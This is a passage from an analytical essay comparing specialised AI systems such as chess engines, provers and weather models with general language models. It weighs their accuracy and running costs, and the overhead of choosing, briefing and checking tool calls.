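In *Delegent*, the leading model, GPT-6.1-Sol, planned each job and wrote the code, while a small general model searched files and ran tests. The pair answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, as many as GPT-6.1-Sol did alone, and the bill for the leading model fell to 41% of its previous level. But about three fifths of the saving on the software tasks came from a short instruction that told the leading model to delegate more and take fewer steps itself. That instruction cut the cost to 60% even when the helpers were copies of the leading model. The cost fell only to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5, which already took far fewer steps.

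*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) found that delegation raised costs on smaller jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 15 attempts at a set of short programming tasks, at $0.136 each. When it had to delegate the coding to Qwen3-Coder, a small model tuned for programming, some attempts failed and the cost per success rose to $0.214 under one set of instructions and $0.199 under another. On a second set of tasks, Opus alone succeeded 45 times out of 45, at $0.153 each. With a small general model helping, it succeeded 12 times, at $1.313 per success. Qwen3-Coder, the closest thing to a specialist in these tests, had no successes on that set, partly because of a strict rule about the form of its answers. These figures exclude the cost of running the small models, so delegation would have cost more per success even if those models were free.

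Both results fit the rule. A task that costs 14 cents leaves very little to save, and the leading model still has to write instructions and read the reply. *Delegent* shows the same pattern. Tasks that took the leading model fewer than 25 steps on its own cost about 60% as much with a helper, though 11% of them cost more. Tasks that took over 200 steps cost about a quarter as much. The small models also did different work, since Jain's had to write the code and the ones in *Delegent* mostly gathered information. Jain mentions another system, Scrouting, in which a small model explores the code and stronger models write the repairs. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, one more than the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solution.

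In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong trained a model with 8 billion parameters to coordinate other systems, rewarding it for correct answers and penalising it for cost and delay. The coordinator could search the web, run code, and call specialised models for mathematics and coding or general models, including GPT-5. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, while GPT-5 with only basic tools such as search and code scored 35.1%. Averaged over this test and another, the coordinator cost 9.2 cents per question and took 8.2 minutes, while GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents and took 19.8 minutes.

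These figures don't show how much the specialists contributed, because the small coordinator also saved money by calling GPT-5 selectively. In another test, the researchers gave the coordinator a different set of models, with new mathematics and coding specialists but without GPT-5. Its score fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents, so a strong general model had probably accounted for much of the earlier performance.

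A general system also needs to be good at choosing when to call other models. GPT-5 did worse when it had the full set of models to call on, scoring 21.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, because it often passed work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Over both tests, this saved 12.4 cents per question but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The saving doesn't make up for the lost accuracy if a correct answer is worth more than about 82 cents.

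The largest saving comes from a banking test. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The work went to cheaper general models with better instructions, so this isn't evidence for specialists either. The costs leave out the developers' time, and the method needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones. Cutting the cost of a $0.20 task to 7% would save 18.6 cents, so it would take about 5,400 tasks to recover $1,000 of developer time.

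*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that agents should use small specialised models by default. It reports no new experiments. Drawing on other work, it says a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. It also estimates that specialised small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests that three existing agents send to large models. If those requests all cost the same now, moving that share to small models would cut the agents' bills by between 36% and 68%. In these estimates, the saving depends far more on the share of requests moved than on the price ratio. For the agent at 60%, the saving is 54% if small models cost a tenth as much and 58% if they cost a thirtieth.

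A small general model would be just as cheap, so the paper's reason for specialising is that a small model fine-tuned for one job should be more reliable at it. The paper also concedes that a specialist's chips are harder to keep busy, and that how this affects costs is unsettled. If a specialist has its own chip at $3 an hour, each task costs $0.002 at 1,500 requests an hour but $0.20 at 15, as much as the general system in the example. The provider of a general model can fill its chips with requests of every kind.

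Independent tests of routers, which again mostly chose among general models, are less encouraging than the studies of single systems. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods across 21 datasets and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that benchmark averaged 68.01 and the best router 71.94, while choosing the best model for every question would have averaged 91.64. The best router achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement. Part of the remaining gap may be luck, since when 33 models guess at a multiple-choice question, at least one will probably be right.

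*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar limit in 21 methods and attributed it to routers learning mostly which models are good on average, and little about which model will get a particular question right. Larger routers and more training data raised accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that the commercial ones tended to be more accurate but also much more expensive, so paying for one doesn't clearly solve the problem.

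The rule depends on each system's chance of success at the task. Those chances are hard to estimate when two general models differ slightly on everything, but may be much easier to estimate when one system is a specialist. Stockfish is better than a language model at practically every chess position, so the caller only has to recognise that the task is chess.

Evidence from real specialists is scarcer. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on experts' decisions about which financial information matters to investors. The model outperformed leading general models at a fraction of their cost, so both performance and cost favoured calling it. The researchers work for the investment firm Bridgewater and collaborated with Thinking Machines Lab, which was promoting the training product they used.

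*The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) tested agents that reuse ready-made code components, each built around a language model. These agents scored 0.51 for delivering finished work, at $2.08 per task. Agents that instead made up to eight fresh attempts, with feedback from running their code, scored 0.34 at about the same cost ($2.07). Using a small general model inside the components preserved 95% of the reusing agents' performance and cut the cost by 24%.

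### What falling prices do to the rule

In October 2026, OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.1-Sol was $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million tokens of output. A task with 20,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output costs $0.20 at those prices, as in the example. It costs $0.40 on Claude Opus 5.5, at the list prices of $4 and $20 that Jain used. Qwen3.8-27B, the larger of the small general models in *Delegent*, costs about $0.02 for the same number of tokens from an outside provider. A specialist that charges $0.002 saves almost 20 cents compared with GPT-6.1-Sol, but less than 2 cents compared with Qwen. If Qwen is good enough, a handling cost of $0.05 is more than the specialist would save.

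Suppose computing costs fall by a factor of four in a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate. The general system's cost drops to 5 cents and the specialist's to 0.05 cents, so the saving shrinks from 19.8 cents to 4.95 cents. If the 5-cent handling cost is all computing, it falls to 1.25 cents and the call still pays. The price of computing then cancels out, and the caller only has to compare how much computing each option uses. But if the handling cost is a fixed fee or a few seconds of someone's attention, it stays at 5 cents and the call no longer pays.

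Cheaper computing doesn't reduce the value of accuracy. If a success is worth $100, a specialist that is four percentage points more accurate adds $4 of value per task. Two such years cut the saving in running costs to about a cent per task, but the extra accuracy is still worth $4. As computing prices fall, the decision therefore depends more on accuracy.

A lower price per token can also fail to make each task cheaper, because people use the cheaper computing for harder work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* tests models on the research that financial analysts do. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.47% accuracy, at $4.83 per test. If a correct answer is worth $100, a specialist that was five percentage points more accurate would add $5 of value per task, which is more than the general system costs to run.

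## Whether specialised systems still outperform general ones

As computing gets cheaper, the case for calling a specialised system depends more on whether it does the task better. Researchers and companies have often compared specialised systems with general ones, but fair comparisons are hard to arrange.

A fair comparison should use specialised and general systems from about the same time, because general models improve so quickly that a specialist can be the best system in January and lose to a new general model in June. Both systems should do the same task under the same rules and with similar budgets, since almost any system scores higher if it can make more attempts. The organisers must also decide whether the general system may use tools. A language model that can call Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, so a contest between the two would only measure the overhead of the call.

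Few published comparisons of specialised and general systems meet all these conditions. Many also report quality but not cost, even though a specialised system can be better on one and worse on the other.

### Chess

Chess engines still play far better than general models. In November 2026, the top general model on chessbenchllm's leaderboard was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with an estimated rating of 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That estimate is based on 13 games and could be off by about 200 points either way. The models play without tools, and a model forfeits the game after two illegal attempts at the same move. Eubos, a modest engine that the leaderboard uses for calibration, has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other.

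Stockfish is much stronger than Eubos. Banks (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which compares engines with one another. The gap of about 1,700 points is only a rough guide because the two ratings use different scales. Even if the difference in scales explained 700 of those points, the remaining 1,000 would mean that the general model could expect about one point from every 300 games.

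The engine is also much cheaper. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 35 cents a game, or just under a cent a move in a 40-move game. One of the engine testers' standard time limits is 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move, on a desktop processor that is now many years old. At an assumed rent of 5 cents an hour for such a processor, each move costs about 0.03 cents, roughly a thirtieth of what Gemini 4 Carbon costs. The real difference is far larger, because Stockfish would need only a fraction of a second to beat a club player.

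The price of having a general model play chess is falling fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released nine months before Gemini 4 Carbon, plays at about the same strength but costs $3.95 a game at its highest setting, 11 times as much as Carbon. Another fall of that size would make the engine's lower price unimportant to someone who plays a few games, but the engine would still win them.

Models don't reliably get better at chess as they improve in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has a rating of 1643 on the chessbenchllm leaderboard's main scale, slightly above the 1587 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are stronger than both, but well behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers probably have little commercial reason to make their models good at chess, because anyone can download a chess engine for free. The leaderboard's maker expects the models to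 do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

Chess engines play so much better than general models that researchers use them to grade the models' answers. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move in 100 unfamiliar positions, counting the choice of the engine Stockfish as correct. When the test came out in December, no leading model scored as much as 40%. The two best of five human players scored 75%.

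### Programming contests

The opposite has happened in programming contests. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, competitors write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. They can submit up to 50 attempts at each problem and get partial credit for solving parts of it.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist system with a later general model on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, for the contest by giving the general model o1 more training on programming problems and adding a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points, about the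 middle of the field. The later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems without a special selection procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI took 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

The comparison was uneven because o3 was newer and had much more training, but specialisation did help. On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673 and the complete o1-ioi system reached 2214, a gain of 541 points. The general o3 then reached 2724, so specialising o1 gained about half as many points as moving from o1 to o3.

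About three quarters of the specialist's gain came from the selection procedure rather than the extra training. The general model, o3, later learned to do part of that selection itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the results with those of its faster one. This example of a general system absorbing a specialist's method fits the bitter lesson.

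In 2025, OpenAI stopped building specialised systems for these contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that a group of its general models would have come sixth among the 330 human competitors at that year's IOI. At the world finals for university teams, its general models solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let the model use more computation on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

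A specialist then produced the best live result at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia trained one of its general models on worked solutions to contest problems. During the contest, the system submitted ten programs at a time for each problem and used their scores to write the next batch. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The entry was unofficial. It followed the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access but used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

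Specialised training raised the model's score on the 2025 problems from 45.5% to 59.4% of the points, with a single attempt at each problem. But GLM-5.2, another general model, which had written the worked solutions used in the training, scored 66.0% on the same test.

Specialisation helped a smaller model more, raising its score from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the larger model's score before specialisation. The smaller model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with the larger model's 55 billion, so it does about an eighteenth of the computation for programs of the same length. That makes it cheaper to run than an older, larger general model, which could matter to someone who had to solve millions of such problems.

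The lead in quality didn't last long. In October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported perfect scores for two general models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on three years of the contest's problems. The 2026 problems appeared after these models had finished training. The models had no internet access and couldn't submit trial answers to see how they scored, so in that respect they faced stricter rules than Nvidia's system.

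They were also much cheaper. Gemini 4 Argon cost $5.31 a problem, or about $32 for a whole olympiad. Nvidia's system would have cost $22,800 if it had used all 760 chips for both five-hour sessions, at $3 an hour for each chip. This comparison is rough because 760 was the peak number of chips and the rental price is a guess. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89% for $1.26 a problem, so a cheap general model now does nearly as well as the best ones.

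### Mathematics

Specialised systems led in olympiad mathematics in 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and its AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal notation. The systems needed several days of computing, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

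A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model and an experimental OpenAI model each earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The olympiad certified only Google's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's answers. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. A company can tune a language model for olympiad problems, so the Chinese companies' scores are weaker evidence for general systems than OpenAI's.

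General models have since solved research problems. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that a general OpenAI model had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

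Specialised systems have also done original work. AxiomProver, made by the mathematics company Axiom, has in some cases gone from an open problem to a complete, computer-checked proof in about 24 hours. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that Axiom's work was "complementary, but different" from OpenAI's, because Axiom pairs human-readable proofs with versions that a computer can check. But general models can also write computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI published checkable versions of its ten results.

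Lean is the usual language for such proofs, and several tests compare how well general models and specialised provers write it. Differences in tools and dates explain why their results seem to conflict. Specialised provers did better in *MathAdv* (2026), where the best one reached a success rate of 21.88% and general models, including GPT-5.4, did only modestly well. Special training raised one model's success rate from 1.25% to 11.25%, and adding a search procedure raised it to 16.56%.

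*LeanCat* (2025) suggests that general models lacked feedback. Without tools, GPT-5.2 proved 7% of the theorems in its test, with four attempts at each. When it could check its proofs in Lean and correct them, it did better than specialised provers that had 32 attempts. Those provers did especially badly on the harder theorems, perhaps because their training consisted mostly of olympiad and undergraduate problems.

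Agents that can use Lean freely have done better still. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic, at proving programs correct. On one set of 32 problems, the agents solved 32 and 31, and Aristotle solved 28. On a harder set of 183, they solved 159 and 136, and Aristotle solved 132. The agent that solved 159 had extra tools for searching and for planning proofs informally. On the harder set, adding these tools improved the score more than switching from Aristotle to the other general agent did.

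A specialised system isn't necessarily better or cheaper than a general one. By October 2026, three general Claude models and a specialised system, AlephProver, had all proved every theorem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level mathematics. The cheapest of the three Claude models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cost 56 cents a problem and took about six minutes, while AlephProver cost $9.35 and took more than 18 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 99% of the theorems at 23 cents each.

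Some researchers combine general and specialised systems. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) gets one proof from a general model and one from a specialised prover, because the general model is better at using a project's own definitions and the specialised prover makes fewer mistakes in Lean's syntax. Its example of a general model is GPT-5, from 2025, and newer models may not need help with syntax.

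### Why mathematicians kept the proof checker

General models have overtaken many of the specialised systems that write proofs, but they still use Lean, an extremely narrow tool, to check the proofs. In Lean, a theorem is a precise description, and a proof is an expression that must fit it. A small core program, the kernel, checks the expression by fixed rules and accepts it only if it fits exactly. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, notes on a lecture at MIT, that nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks all of it.

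A general model can also review proofs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, which matter more when another model is searching for a proof. Suppose a reviewer misses the error in 1% of false proofs. If a system produces 1,000 false proofs of the same statement, about ten will pass, and the system will almost certainly claim a proof it doesn't have. More computing power makes this worse because the system can produce more false proofs. A bug-free kernel would reject all of them. General models therefore get more value from an exact checker as they become able to search more widely.

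The Lean checker also lets people who have never met each prove part of a large theorem and rely on the other parts. This solves what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. A general model could write its own checker quite easily, but mathematicians would have less reason to trust it than a program that thousands of people already use and that other programs can double-check. Lean also has a large library of proved results to build on.

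Writing the proofs does not require a specialised system. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's creator, describes a general AI with no special training in theorem proving. It translated a widely used file-compression library into Lean and proved that the translation was correct for every possible input.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts a list, but states only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement. Catching that mistake requires understanding what people want, so a person or a general system still has to do it.

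### Weather, proteins and chip design

Weather models work on data that a language model can hardly read or write. A global grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. If each point has 200 numbers for temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 200 million numbers. Even at one token per number, that is 200 times what the largest current Claude context window holds. Writing out one forecast snapshot would cost over $2,000 at $10 per million tokens and take 24 days at 100 tokens a second. A general system that needs a forecast should call a weather model and read only the few numbers that matter.

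Proteins are different because their data is small enough for a language model to handle. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein of 400 amino acids has about 3,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Listing their positions takes about 9,000 numbers, which is shorter than many reports that language models write. But a language model lacks the skill of a specialist like AlphaFold. A developer could train one network on both language and protein structures, but would have little reason to while a language model can call a good specialist with a single line of text.

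Specialists don't always do better at numerical work, though. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a chip-design test of arranging an image-recognition network's calculations on a chip to use little energy and time. The score is energy multiplied by time, so lower is better. DOSA, a 2023 method designed for this problem, scored 80.2. An agent running Gemma-4-31B, a medium-sized general model, scored 43.1. The agent could propose an arrangement, get its score and try again, so it didn't have to do the numerical work itself. A general system can apparently beat a specialist on data that aren't text if it has a good way to test its ideas.

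### Robots and medicine

Controlling a robot also limits how long a model can take to respond. If a robot's motors need a new command every 20 milliseconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce only two tokens between commands. A general model can still control a robot by choosing what to do next and leaving the movements to faster software.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model built for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The first figure comes from ten simulated tasks and the second from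 a single kind of job in a real factory, so they don't show that the specialised model is better. Nobody has published results for both models on the same tasks.

The match is closer in medicine. Mansuri and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to train a specialised model to read head-scan reports. It did almost as well as GPT-4o on the same reports at about a fifteenth of the running cost, so its only advantage was cost. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current general model might well be more accurate, and a hospital would then have to weigh the extra accuracy against the price.

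### Specialised agents in an auction

Most of these contests pit one system against another, but Qi and colleagues let many agents compete for work in a small artificial economy to see which would survive. Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition for when it should act. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions are met acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

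Suppose an agent that searches company filings bids 3, and an agent that does calculations bids 5. The search agent acts first and pays 3 to the system. The calculating agent then pays 5 to the search agent, finishes the job and collects a reward of 10. The search agent has made a profit of 2 and the calculating agent a profit of 5. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. Rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

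In a test on financial research, most agents had only one of four tools. The researchers then added a generalist with all four. It multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks but soon shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in two kinds of search grew to between five and eight agents each. According to the researchers, this happened because the specialists' instructions became more precise, while the generalist's filled up with advice for many different situations. In the main experiments, the whole economy of agents averaged 52.5% on this test, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool.

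Qi and colleagues used the same model for every agent, with fixed weights, and varied only the prompts, tools and limits. The experiment therefore shows that a general model can work better with narrow instructions than with broad ones. It provides no evidence that a model with narrower training would do better, and a general system could get the same benefit by giving separate copies of itself separate jobs. The arrangement may also take a lot of computation, because every agent has to call the model at each step to check whether its condition applies, so 20 agents need 20 checks before any of them acts.

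### What predicts a lasting lead

In the programming results, Nvidia's specialised versions beat the models they were built from. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation when both systems start from the same model. But a buyer can choose any system on the market, and in programming and mathematics the next general model has usually overtaken the last specialist, so a specialist needs some further advantage to keep its lead.

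The clearest advantage of specialised systems is cheap, exact search. A chess engine can examine millions of positions for almost nothing, and a language model can't match that by reasoning in words. But a general system can build such an engine itself. The coding agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study wrote chess engines for an estimated $2 to $30, and the best played at roughly the level that Gemini 4 Carbon reaches by its own reasoning. At 35 cents a game, $30 pays for only about 85 of Gemini's games. Even without Stockfish, a general system with many games to play would do better to write an engine than to think about every move, so the advantage of specialised programs doesn't protect the companies that sell them.

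Specialised systems that only propose contest programs or proofs quickly lost their lead to general models, because success in both tasks can be tested exactly. Programming contests and the proof checker Lean give clear feedback, which developers can use to train general models and the models can use to correct themselves. The checkers that supply this feedback, meanwhile, became more useful.

Specialised systems have an advantage when a task involves too much non-text data to pass through a language model, as in weather forecasting. The chip-design result suggests that when there is less data, a general system can manage with a simulator and a few hundred numbers. Specialists may keep their advantage longer where time limits are tight, because a controller that has 20 milliseconds to act can't use a better answer that arrives late. A general model may become fast enough for today's robots,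 but a smaller network on the same hardware will still respond sooner.

Private data can make a specialised system better than a general one, but only while the owner withholds the data from the general system. A hospital's records might train an excellent specialised model. If the hospital also let a general model read them, that model might do the job equally well, and the specialised one would have to compete on price.

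## The cost of choosing, briefing and checking a specialist

Even a cheap and accurate specialist isn't worth calling if the cost of handling the call exceeds the gain. That cost has four main parts: choosing the specialist, briefing it, separating its share of the work from the rest, and checking its answer. Researchers have measured all four, though mostly with web search, calculators and teams of general models rather than systems like the chess engine Stockfish.

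### Finding a specialist and knowing it is good

A general system usually learns that a specialist exists from a written description. Developers can put every description into the context window or let the model search a catalogue. The search feature described in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* matches queries against tools' names and descriptions. A tool called search_customer_orders, with a sentence on what it returns, is therefore easier to find than one called query_db_orders with the description "Execute order query", even if the second tool works better.

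Choosing a specialist gets harder as the number of options grows. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also found that an agent gets worse at selecting skills once its library passes a certain size, but attributed the decline to skills that are easy to confuse rather than to the number of skills alone. If so, a model should have little trouble finding the one chess engine among 200 office tools, but more trouble choosing between five translation services.

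A caller can test a specialist on tasks with known answers, since a description doesn't show how good it is. Suppose the caller wants a specialist that is right 99% of the time. One that is right only 95% of the time would get 50 out of 50 about once in 13 attempts, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that a specialist is better than that. The 50 calls cost ten cents at $0.002 each, but if an expert charges $5 for each correct answer, the test costs $250. That adds 2.5 cents to each call if the caller makes 10,000 of them, or $2.50 if it makes 100. Testing is therefore worthwhile for frequent tasks, or when many callers can share the results, but not for a task that comes up a few times a year.

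### Needless calls and missed ones

A system that knows about a good specialist still has to recognise when to use it. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that didn't, in fields including medicine, law and finance. All 19 skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the questions that required it. Seventeen made needless calls on at most 1.61% of the other questions, and the exceptions were two Llama 3.1 models. The larger Llama model made needless calls 78% of the time, while a Qwen model of about the same size made none, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at judging when to use a tool.

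Other studies found many more needless calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested six leading models on school mathematics. The models called tools almost as often on questions they could usually answer alone (0.53 calls per question) as on questions they usually got wrong (0.58). With tools available, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on the easy questions and rose from 16% to 46% on the hard ones. Chance probably explains part of both changes, because the researchers sorted the questions by the models' scores without tools, and unusually good or bad scores tend to move towards the average on a second try. The models Soni tested may have made so few needless calls because Soni instructed them when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

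Whether a model needs a tool depends on the model as well as the question. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four small open models on each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. By this strict standard, the models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. One model called the calculator needlessly on 38% of the arithmetic questions, and another failed to call it when needed on 39%.

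Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could often detect whether a model needed a tool. The models therefore often had the information they needed to decide correctly, and most of their mistakes arose because they didn't act on it.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they choose badly whether to search the web. The researchers asked seven models to describe people, places and other things that real users had mentioned to ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. If it had searched only where searching helped, it would have searched on 39% of them and scored 0.94. Nobody could make those choices perfectly without hindsight, and part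 of the gap is luck, because the same model gives slightly different answers each time. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish needing help from benefiting from a particular tool. A model can use its own record of success and failure to learn when it needs help, and small classifiers predicted this fairly well. They were much less reliable at predicting whether a tool would improve the answer, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A general system that can identify protein structures as a weakness still has to learn separately which protein model would help.

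### Training models to call less

Agents make needless calls partly because of how they are trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts and gets a reward for success. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless call doesn't reduce it. Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of training increased the number of rounds of tool use by up to 65%. When they rewarded efficiency as well as correctness, tool use fell by 66.7% in a small model and 60.7% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports a smaller cut of 18%, with average accuracy up by 1.85 points.

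A crude penalty on calls can make training worse. If a right answer earns one point and each call deducts half a point, a right answer with two calls scores the same as a wrong answer with none. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that a common training method learns nothing when all the attempts at a question get the same score. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *AdaTIR* (2026) takes difficulty into account, and it cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. In the same study, an earlier method that penalised calls lost accuracy.

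Models can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and mathematics questions, which usually call for running code. In one version, they added an irrelevant label resembling a web reference to every factual question. The agent then searched the web for 40% of school mathematics questions when they carried the label, and for under 1% of the same questions without it. It picked up this habit only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for running code, where it had made little progress. A further penalty, applied whenever another model judged a call unnecessary, removed the effect without reducing accuracy.

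Penalties do less to help a model choose between tools. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), training with penalties cut redundant calls from 13.5% to 1.0% in models that work with images, but picking the wrong tool remained the most common failure. A model is less likely to make that mistake when a specialist's field is as clearly defined as chess.

### Paying for the same text again and again

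Briefing a model uses more tokens than the request itself contains, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight models solving 500 software problems four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most of these tokens were input, including old messages, files and tool results that the model had already read. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), a guest article on VentureBeat by an engineer who runs such systems, also gives the 1,200 figure.

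If each of 30 steps adds a 2,000-token result to the conversation, the results contain 60,000 tokens in total, but the model processes 930,000, because it reads the first result 30 times, the next 29 times, and so on. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total. Providers cache the processed text and charge less for reusing it, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that this lowers the price without reducing the number of tokens processed. When Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, these discounted tokens were still the largest item.

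This favours specialists that take a short question and return a short answer. A chess move adds a few tokens to every later step, while a 50-page report adds tens of thousands.

Tool descriptions add to the cost before any work starts. In Anthropic's example, five common office and programming services bring 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading them once costs 11 cents, more than half the 20 cents that the general system in the earlier example spends on its whole task. Reading them at each of 20 steps costs $2.20 without caching, or about 32 cents if every reading after the first gets a 90% discount.

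Anthropic's tool search feature loads a tool's description only when the model looks for it. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the text in the context window at the start from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, or from 15 cents to under 2 cents at the same price per token. In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, the feature also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Spring's *Smart Tool Selection* (2025), which describes a separate version for models from several companies, reports token savings of 34% to 64%. Anthropic's version is now on by default in its software for building agents, according to its *Tool search*.

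A system with only a few specialists doesn't have this problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each. At that rate, the seven tools in the Stockfish connector would take up at most 2,800 tokens, which cost about half a cent to read once.

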